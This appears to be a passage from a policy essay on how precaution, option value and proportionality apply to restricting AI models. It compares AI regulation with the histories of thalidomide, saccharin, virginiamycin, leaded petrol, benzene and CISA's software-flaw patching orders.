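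The argument for waiting depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer offered the model through its own online service, it could release now and shut the service down after a year if the trial went badly. This option would be worth $6.9 billion, slightly more than waiting. The value of learning is therefore a strong reason to delay publishing weights, but a weak reason to delay a service that the developer can actually shut down before it does serious harm.

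How people learn also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts about AI arrive only through use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that nobody can easily tell whether AI will replace workers without putting it on the market, so slowing it down makes little sense unless the rollout is irreversible. For hacking and biology, researchers can learn a good deal before release from cyber ranges and laboratory trials, but delaying release is mostly a loss if nobody runs them.

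A regulator also has to decide how long to wait, but *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) stresses that regulators often cannot know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether learning is possible at all. Companies know more but have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully when they disagree with the regulator about how far to go.

One response is to limit how fast a technology is scaled up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. At each date, the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and it raises the cap only as the evidence allows. The company may stop short of the cap if it privately learns something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better worst case, whatever the company learns.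 Among policies with that guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. If the damage would be large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

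A speed limit resembles a staged release, so the proof gives some support to staged releases. But the model assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled. The British institute's warning about AI models that companies use internally for months suggests that regulators often can't.

#### When learning favours acting later

Expecting better information can also be a reason to take fewer precautions now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes something that may be toxic, where the damage depends on the total amount consumed. If scientists will soon know more, the society can wait and cut back only if necessary. But bad news might then force it to cut back sharply, which is a reason to consume less today.

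Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, the prospect of learning favours early restraint only if "prudence", which measures how strongly an uncertain future makes people save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In a common model of preferences, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption *c*, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, which leaves unsettled whether the condition holds.

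Gollier and colleagues simulated how the prospect of better information affects early consumption. With γ at 0.5, that prospect cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when the society could not reduce its accumulated exposure faster than the substance decayed. With γ at 2, more information sometimes raised early consumption and sometimes lowered it.

Publishing a model's weights is a single irreversible act, so it is close to Arrow and Fisher's case, and the argument for waiting is fairly robust. Gradually expanding the use of a model whose harms build up over time is closer to the toxic substance case, where expecting to know more next year doesn't by itself favour either side.

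Restrictions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad's point that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly recover its money. A company that shuts down a product may lose the team that built it, and patients may die while a useful model is unavailable. In the published-weights example, waiting for a decisive trial is still better than immediate release unless the pause has more than about a 78% chance of becoming permanent. For a service that the developer could switch off, waiting was already slightly worse, and any chance of a permanent pause strengthens the case for release. An expiry date on the restriction helps in both cases because it makes a permanent pause less likely.

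### When the worst case dominates the sum

The worked example used a single figure for the loss, but catastrophes come in many sizes, and the regulator should add up the expected losses from all of them. If a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step up adds only a tenth as much to the total as the one before, so the regulator can ignore the most extreme losses. If a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest loss the regulator is willing to consider.

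Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may be a problem of the second kind. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Experience teaches people a lot about ordinary outcomes and very little about extreme ones.
2. Anyone who has to estimate how variable a system is from limited data should therefore give extreme outcomes a probability that falls slowly as they get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
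3. Each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, and in the model this harm grows faster than the probability falls.
4. The amount worth giving up today to secure a little more consumption in that future then has no upper limit.

An analyst can restore a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, for instance by assigning a value to the survival of civilisation. But the answer then depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known limit. He asked whether taking it literally would freeze all progress, and recommended deciding case by case. His short list of possible "nightmare scenarios" included pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change was much more critical, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition.

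William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), argues more fully that the theorem holds only if society treats losing all consumption as infinitely bad. Such a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, and real societies do not behave that way.

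Nordhaus also used data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to check whether economic collapses have a fat enough tail for Weitzman's theorem to apply. Across all the serious declines, halving the output that remained made a collapse roughly 19 times rarer. At about that rate, the theorem would require people to be more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. Among the very worst collapses, halving the remaining output made a collapse only about five times rarer, although there were few cases. The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because each of those countries could trade with and get aid from a functioning outside world. It includes no global collapse, and Weitzman was worried about this sort of gap in experience.

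Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be. The action rule accounts for this by multiplying the loss by the share of the risk that a policy removes. If another company will release an equally capable model within weeks, withdrawing the first one removes little of the extreme risk, so even a much larger loss may add little to the case for withdrawal. A safeguard that every developer has to adopt could remove far more of the risk.

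Weitzman answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus's modest recommendations also depended on assumptions that nobody could verify. One was a formula for the damage from extreme heat, which economists used largely out of habit. Another plausible formula led to much stricter limits on emissions. The dispute is still open. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate models did not support the dismal theorem, while the third did when the distant future carried enough weight.

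A regulator should include extreme losses in the calculation but be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on them alone, because the same reasoning can often support the opposite policy. Weitzman asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and had no general answer.

### Proportionality without probabilities

Even when nobody can calculate the expected loss, a government needs a way to match the measure to the threat. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends a version of precaution that does this without requiring exact probabilities. He wants to answer the familiar dilemma that weak precaution seems trivial while strong precaution, as Sunstein objected, forbids the measures it recommends.

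Steel's account has three parts. The first is that a government should avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty stop it from acting. The second is a statement that links a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution, each of which can be adjusted, such as "If there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible." The third is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the statement used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

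Suppose a government withdraws an AI model under the rule "if there is some evidence that an action could lead to serious harm, do not take it". There is also some evidence that the withdrawal would leave hospitals with software flaws they could have repaired with the model's help, so the rule forbids the withdrawal too and cannot justify it. The government could require stronger evidence or a worse harm, such as a laboratory trial showing that beginners could use the model to help cause a pandemic. Withdrawing the model might then be consistent with the rule, unless equally good evidence showed that losing the model would be just as dangerous.

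Efficiency is easier to apply when the danger is unknown, because a regulator that knows almost nothing about the danger can still tell which precaution to try first. In the worked example, the safeguard removes 128 times as much risk per dollar as the withdrawal. That ratio doesn't depend on the probability of danger, the added chance of catastrophe or the size of the loss, because those factors are the same for both measures.

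Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as "catastrophic" or "irreversible", so two officials could apply the same statement of the principle differently. Manson also worries that the same harm could be counted two or three times, because Steel would allow caution to influence both how scientists interpret evidence and what governments do with it. In AI testing, a laboratory might err on the side of caution by calling a borderline result dangerous, and a regulator might then set a low threshold for the same reason, without realising that the result already included a safety margin. It would be better for testers to report the plain result and its error rates, and for the regulator to add the margin once, in public.

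British safety regulation has a related standard, under which whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is stricter than the action rule, which lets them stop once the cost exceeds the benefit. If the loss is $500 billion, the withdrawal in the example costs 32 times what it prevents, so even the stricter standard probably wouldn't require it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests the standard for advanced AI, partly because even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity of the risk infinite. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so applying the standard still requires someone to put a limit on the loss.

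EU law gives more weight to protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", and a court ruling that health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests. This makes it easier to decide whether to restrict a model when the restriction would only reduce a company's profit. It helps much less when either choice could harm people's health, for example when a model could help both attackers and hospitals.

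### Numbers that nobody has

Nobody knows the main inputs to the action rule. Measuring how often a test flags safe models requires a set of models already known to be safe, and no such set exists for large-scale harm. The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's results made one of the few attempts to estimate the added chance of catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 rose by 0.5 percentage points under a hypothetical fivefold gain for beginners. That is more than the 0.2 points in the worked example, but their predictions about the trial had been poor.

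Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the added chance and the loss could each be ten times too high or ten times too low, the expected loss from a flagged model could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $25 billion, rather than $250 million. Even the safeguard would be a waste of money at the low end of that range, while the withdrawal would easily be worth its cost at the high end.

The three positions on regulation largely reflect different guesses about these numbers. Supporters of early action expect irreversible losses in the trillions, so they consider a 25% probability more than enough to justify acting. People who would wait for documented harm think that a model adds little to what attackers can already do, and that restrictions remove little risk and cost more than officials admit. On those estimates, most measures aren't justified. Supporters of compulsory testing think that governments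 can improve the estimates cheaply enough to make it worth doing so before deciding on restrictions, which is true only if the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Better tests would narrow the disagreement about whether a model is dangerous, and uplift trials would help measure how much danger it adds. Neither would show how large the worst loss could be or what people would give up by doing without the model. In the worked example, the size of that loss determined whether withdrawing the model was worthwhile.

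## How drugs, chemicals and software flaws are regulated on tests

Regulators of medicines, food and chemicals have acted on test results for most of a century, although they have rarely had good figures for all the inputs to the action rule. Their experience is relevant to questions the rule leaves open, such as who has to supply the evidence and what happens when a test misleads. The four cases in the table differ widely on both questions.

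| Case | Who must prove what | What triggers action | How well the test predicts harm | How to reverse the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New medicines, US | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective | Worrying data, or too little data | Animal tests catch most but not all of the harms that appear in people | The maker supplies better evidence |
| Saccharin, US, 1977 | The regulator needed only to find that the sweetener caused cancer in an animal | Bladder tumours in rats | Badly, because the cause was peculiar to rats | Congress suspended the ban, and agencies cleared saccharin over the next three decades |
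| Virginiamycin in animal feed, EU, 1998 | The authorities needed scientific support for the risk, but not proof | Signs that resistance could pass from farm animals to people | Experts disagreed at the time | A review by the end of 2000, which did not lift the ban |
| Software flaws, US agencies | The government's cyber agency must have reliable evidence of an attack to list a flaw, but since 2026 a flaw can be urgent without it | A real attack, or a dangerous enough combination of features | Severity scores do badly, because attackers use only a few per cent of flaws | The deadline changes when the facts do |

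AI differs from most of these products in that its misuse involves an adversary who can change tactics, the product changes within months, and people use it for almost anything.

### Medicines

Since 1938, American law has required manufacturers to show that a drug is safe before selling it, according to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress added the requirement a year after a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. But under the 1938 law, approval was automatic if the agency failed to act on an application in time.

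In 1960, the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, the application to sell the sedative thalidomide as one of her first assignments. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Global Health NOW reports that Kelsey distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. The company withdrew its application after doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects.

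Kelsey held thalidomide back because the company had not shown that it was safe. No test had shown her that it would deform babies, and one of her early specific worries was nerve damage in adults. Her decision prevented a great deal of suffering, and people often cite it as proof that early action works. It mainly supports giving regulators the power to withhold approval until there is enough evidence of safety. It is weaker support for banning a product because of one particular prediction.

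The 1962 drug amendments followed documented harm, most of it in other countries. The births of thousands of deformed infants in Europe drew public attention to a bill already before Congress, according to an archived FDA history. The amendments required makers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report bad reactions after it went on sale. Proof of effectiveness alone would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs when a deadline passed, which Kelsey had avoided by repeatedly declaring the thalidomide application incomplete. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would create a similar automatic approval for AI models.

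When the FDA reviewed older products under the new standard, it found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Companies had sold some of them for over 20 years, and ordinary use by doctors and patients had not shown whether they worked. The evidence for AI safeguards may be similarly weak, since developers say their safeguards work but mostly do not have to prove it.

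#### Stopping a trial because of animal data

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must show the FDA its evidence, which at that stage comes largely from animals. The agency can stop the trial with a "clinical hold". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it may impose a hold on a first trial in people if volunteers would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Liver damage in dogs could be enough. The agency may also impose a hold if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It therefore doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous or even probably dangerous.

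NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) advises companies to test on an animal that reasonably reflects how the treatment works in people, and to discuss the choice with the FDA beforehand. It adds that impurities the animal study did not cover often raise concerns about gene therapies, and that a company may then have to run more studies or change how it makes the product.

A hold is fairly easy to reverse. The FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before imposing one, and most potential holds end at that stage. If the agency does impose a hold, it must reply within 30 days after the company has answered every point, according to FDA guidance. Ending a whole research programme requires more procedure. The agency normally has to propose it first and let the company respond, under federal regulations (eCFR).

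These protections are important because animals do not always react as people do. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people. Animal studies had shown 71% of the toxic effects, but studies in rodents alone had shown 43%. Thalidomide does little harm to unborn rats and mice at doses that deform unborn rabbits. The survey included only drugs that had harmed people, so it does not measure how often animal tests raise false alarms.

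Releasing an AI model in stages resembles the sequence of drug trials, which begins with a few dozen volunteers. In 1951, Congress limited some drugs to people with a prescription. A rule that lets only people who have shown that they do security work use a model's hacking abilities would have much the same purpose.

A drug trial may take years, but the drug sold afterwards is the same molecule that was tested. By contrast, the British institute's first result on Claude Mythos Preview was out of date in a month. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, which lets it compare the benefits and risks for those patients. Nobody could write a comparable list of uses for a general-purpose model. Finally, a model's safeguards face attackers looking for jailbreaks, a problem that drug trials don't have.

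The clinical hold is probably the most useful part of drug law to copy. A regulator could delay a release because the developer had not run a specified test, but it would have to tell the developer exactly what was missing and respond within 30 days of receiving the results. This would suit a model that nobody outside the company uses yet, but holding one that hospitals already rely on would be more like taking an approved drug away from patients.

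### Saccharin

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported on rats fed a diet of up to 5% saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Males whose mothers had also eaten it developed more bladder tumours than usual. A person would have to drink roughly 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose.

The FDA proposed a ban that March. It had little choice, because the Delaney Clause of a 1958 law barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose, how the cancer arose, or what people would lose from a ban. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. In November Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered more research, and made manufacturers print a cancer warning on their products. It kept renewing the block until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991.

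Researchers eventually worked out why saccharin gave rats cancer. At very high doses, it forms crystals in the urine of male rats, which is unusually rich in protein and minerals. The crystals injure the bladder lining, which grows back repeatedly, and tumours sometimes follow. Human urine has a different composition, and large studies of patients had found no clear link between saccharin and bladder cancer. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected human carcinogens in 2000, and Congress dropped the warning the same year.

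The experiment was sound. Toxicologists use high doses to make effects large enough to see in a small study. If a chemical causes cancer in one animal in 10,000, only about one in 200 studies of 50 rats would include a case. AI testers similarly switch off safeguards and leave out defenders to find out whether an ability exists at all. In both cases, the result can be accurate and people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about ordinary conditions.

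The Delaney Clause was also an if-then rule, but a badly designed one. It tied the strictest measure to the weakest kind of finding, with no intermediate step and no review. AI thresholds could repeat that mistake by requiring a developer to withdraw any model that finishes a cyber range once. Congress's substitute, a label and more research, fit the evidence better. It imposed little burden while scientists studied whether results in rats were a good guide to the risk to people.

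Saccharin differs from AI in how long a judgment about a test stays valid. Rats and people differ in the same way now as they did in 1977, so the question was largely closed once somebody had explained the tumours. The difference between a simulated network and a real one keeps changing, because models improve and attackers learn to use them, whereas nobody was trying to make saccharin more dangerous. A regulator that had good reason in April to dismiss a test on an undefended network would have to look again by December, when a model had taken over a much harder one.

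### Virginiamycin

Farmers used to add small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed because it made healthy animals grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it, spread to people, and withstand a closely related medicine that hospitals needed for infections other drugs could no longer treat.

Denmark banned the feed additive virginiamycin in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the EU. In July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and asked for more data. In December the Council, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

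In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the authorities could act before anyone became ill and before scientists had fully established how large the risk was, as long as the scientific data available at the time gave adequate evidence of the risk. The court also held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified, or demand that a product carry no risk at all.

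The court held that experts assess the danger and politicians decide how much of it the public should bear. Politicians may depart from their experts' advice, as the Council had, but they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The Council could point to resistant bacteria in animals and people, a plausible way for the resistance to spread, and a Danish experiment in live rats. No study had shown that virginiamycin in feed had made a human infection untreatable.

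A cyber range result would probably meet this standard. It comes from an experiment that other people can repeat, and by the end of 2026 attackers had been documented doing similar things. A written biology test is a harder case, since the largest laboratory trial found no clear overall gain for beginners. Pfizer's objection would apply most strongly to a permanent ban on superintelligence that did not depend on any test. The standard limits what EU authorities may do, but the court did not say that they must act whenever the evidence meets it.

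Bacteria are closer to an adversary than anything in drug approval or the saccharin dispute, because they adapt to whatever people use against them. But they adapt without a plan, and monitoring can track the change over years, whereas a criminal group can switch to another model in an afternoon. The ban on virginiamycin also placed little burden on farmers. Sweden had stopped using antibiotics to promote growth in 1986, and farmers elsewhere could change how they kept their animals. Restricting a general-purpose model would affect many more users, some of whom would have no good substitute.

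The regulation required the European Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, using surveillance of resistance in animals. This was sensible because the evidence for the ban was incomplete. The ban stayed, and in 2006 the EU ended the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters. In Danish chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that was resistant to virginiamycin fell from about two-thirds in 1997 to one-third in 2000. This suggests that the ban reduced resistance in the bacteria, but it also means that part of the damage was reversible, which slightly weakens the case for acting so early.

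### Leaded petrol and benzene

American courts look to what the particular statute requires, because they have no general precautionary principle to apply. Two rulings four years apart show how much can depend on the statute's requirements.

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in stages. Everybody agreed that large amounts of lead are poisonous, but studies conflicted on whether the amounts people absorbed from car exhaust did any harm. Ethyl, which made the additive, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm before restricting it.

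The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that a danger is less than an injury, so a law against endangering people allows action before anyone is hurt. The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where the evidence is uncertain because the science is new, but the agency still needed a rational basis and could not rely on guesses. The majority also said that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. This is close to the action rule, which multiplies probability by loss.

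Ethyl had also raised a version of the marginal-risk objection. People also take in lead from food, water and old paint, and Ethyl thought the EPA should have to show that lead from cars was dangerous by itself. The court let the EPA treat car exhaust as a significant addition to a total that was already too high. A regulator could argue the same about an AI model that slightly raises the success rate of attackers who already have other tools. But the EPA could measure total lead exposure by testing people's blood, and average blood lead in the US fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead. Nobody has a comparable measure of what AI adds to attacks.

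In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), by contrast, the US Supreme Court struck down a limit set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA had cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that since nobody had found a safe level of a carcinogen, it should set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

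The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

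In 1987 OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million that the court had struck down. The court's demand for numbers led to a much better justification, but it also left workers under the old limit for most of a decade, at an estimated risk nearly 100 times the justices' marker for significant risk.

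An AI law modelled on Benzene would need careful wording. The flagged model in the worked example was only 25% likely to be dangerous, so a regulator that had to show it was probably dangerous would lose. A regulator that had to show only a significant risk could argue that the model added, on average, a one in 2,000 chance of catastrophe every year, which is well above the threshold. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress would be wise to specify which standard the regulator must meet.

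Both chemicals behave the same way every year and harm people even when no one misuses them. OSHA could estimate deaths because many workers had breathed benzene and some had become ill. An AI regulator has no comparable set of past catastrophic attacks to draw on. A strict reading of Benzene would therefore be much harder for an AI regulator to meet than for OSHA, while Ethyl's standard would leave that regulator a great deal of discretion.

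### Software flaws

Software security is the only one of these cases that involves people deliberately trying to do harm. The US government has twice changed its policy on which flaws its agencies must fix first, the second time partly in response to AI.

US federal deadlines for fixing software flaws were at first based on how much harm a flaw could do. *BOD 19-02*, a 2019 order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave civilian agencies 15 days to fix a "critical" flaw in a system reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix a "high" one. These labels come from a standard score based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that could do. Like a capability test, the score measures what an attacker could achieve and doesn't account for whether anyone has tried.

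Severity scores turned out to be a poor guide to attacks. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in 2021, explains that many flaws rated critical are so complex, or need such special conditions, that people have exploited them only in laboratories. Attackers often combine several lower-rated flaws, using one to get in and others to gain more control. According to CISA, attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws.

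The 2021 order created a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw goes on the list only if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear fix. Agencies then had two weeks to repair most newly published flaws on the list. The order was therefore based almost entirely on documented misuse. If CISA was not fully satisfied with the evidence of an attack, it kept a note of the flaw but left it off the list.

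Other estimates of the share of flaws that attackers ever use are also low, though they vary:

- NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that put it at 5%.
- Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* reports that only 0.5% of published flaws are on CISA's list, and that the list leaves out 94% of those with evidence of exploitation. Together these figures imply that attackers have used roughly 8%.
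- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compares the newly exploited flaws in each period with the newly published ones. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, as publication grew much faster than exploitation.

A list that requires documented harm can omit flaws that attackers are already using. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable decoy machines it had set up, but CISA had listed only 12 of them. Within two days of disclosure, attackers were also using half of the exploited flaws that CISA studied, so an agency that took the full two weeks would often have been too late.

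#### The change in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both orders. It gave AI as a reason, writing that its use "may further narrow the time defenders have to react", as CISA (2026) put it in the announcement. The new deadlines depend on four questions: whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can reach the system from the internet, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, of which these are six:

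| Known attacks | Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Total control | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | Yes | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | No | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

A known attack still counts for more than any other single factor, since on its own it sets a deadline of 14 days, while each of the others alone allows at least 60. But a flaw that nobody has ever exploited can now require repair within three days if it has all three of the other features. The policy that came closest to waiting for documented misuse has therefore moved partway back towards acting on what an attacker could do.

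CISA acted before the data clearly showed a need. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier years. They had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, close to the rate for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that AI's effect was "real but modest". His data end in June, before the rise in exploited flaws that Google recorded in August, so the case for CISA's early action now looks stronger.

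CISA could act early because it kept the overall burden light, requiring urgent repairs for a few flaws and relaxing the deadlines for many others. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). AI regulators could similarly require less of models that have no worrying combination of abilities, access and users.

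The decisions are also easy to undo. Deadlines change with the facts, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates*, so an unexploited flaw in the three-day group gets 60 days if the agency disconnects the affected system from the internet. CISA will also reconsider the deadlines every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Under the 2021 order, CISA would remove a flaw from the list only if the repair caused a worse problem than the flaw, and would put it back once the software's maker had corrected the repair. This is a practical version of Steel's demand that a precaution should not do the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

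Software flaws closely resemble AI risks when the danger is an ordinary break-in, from which the first victim can usually recover. In both cases, attackers adapt, the product changes constantly, and all other organisations can take warning from an attack on one.

A software flaw is also a much narrower target for regulation than an AI model, because it sits in one product and usually has a specific repair. CISA will not list a flaw until a repair exists. A model's ability to hack has no such repair, since defenders use the same skill to find flaws. CISA's orders also bind the agencies that use the software and place no duty on the companies that wrote it. Applying this approach directly to AI would make hospitals and banks responsible for protecting themselves and place no duty on developers.

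Agencies may not be able to repair software flaws as quickly as CISA orders. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon survey in which organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median repair took 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The directive gave agencies 180 days to prepare, ending on 7 December 2026.

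## How often precaution has proved mistaken

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide turned out to be needed, but the proposed ban on saccharin did not. A government deciding whether to restrict an AI model would like to know which outcome is more common, because a worrying test result deserves more weight if most early restrictions prove necessary. Researchers have tried to count, but their results depend a good deal on who collects the cases and what they call a mistake.

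### The cost of delay

The best-known collection is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers about the environment. Its 14 case studies cover hazards that governments had once considered harmless at ordinary levels of exposure. For each one, the contributors asked when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, and what resulted from their action or inaction. A second volume followed in 2013, with leaded petrol among its cases.

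In Britain, a century passed between the first warning about asbestos and the complete ban in 1999. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* starts with Lucy Deane, a factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust had injured workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile works. Britain introduced rules on dust in 1931, after a government study found lung disease in two-thirds of workers with at least 20 years in the job, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. An estimate made for Greenpeace suggests that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to one deadly cancer was widely accepted, instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders.

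The asbestos case, like the tobacco case, supports acting before harm less strongly than it first appears to, because Deane was describing people who were already injured. It mostly shows how slowly governments can act once they have the evidence.

One problem with waiting is that evidence of harm may come only after conditions have changed. The diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became less dusty in the meantime, so the industry could always say that the sick workers had breathed the bad air of the past and that current conditions were safe. The same problem arises faster with AI. By the time investigators have traced an attack to one model, its developer may have replaced it and can say that the new model has better safeguards.

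Leaded petrol is closer to the AI question because the first warning came before it was widely used. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect along busy streets. About a dozen workers died making the additive in 1924 and 1925. Ethyl, which later fought the Environmental Protection Agency in court, suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee of scientists investigated.

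The committee had seven months and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. The United States finished removing lead from petrol only in 1995. Average blood lead fell by more than 90% during the phase-out, although manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and household paint. By one estimate, the resulting gain in children's intelligence is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an account from outside the agency, agrees that the product spread around the world despite the warnings of the 1920s.

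The committee was fairly honest in its report that the test was short and small. The serious mistake was to treat a provisional clean result as permanent, and nobody had a duty to check it.

### Counting false alarms

The agency knew that a collection of missed dangers would look one-sided. For the 2001 volume, it invited industry representatives to submit cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary. They pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples, but on closer examination nobody was willing to defend even the best half dozen in print.

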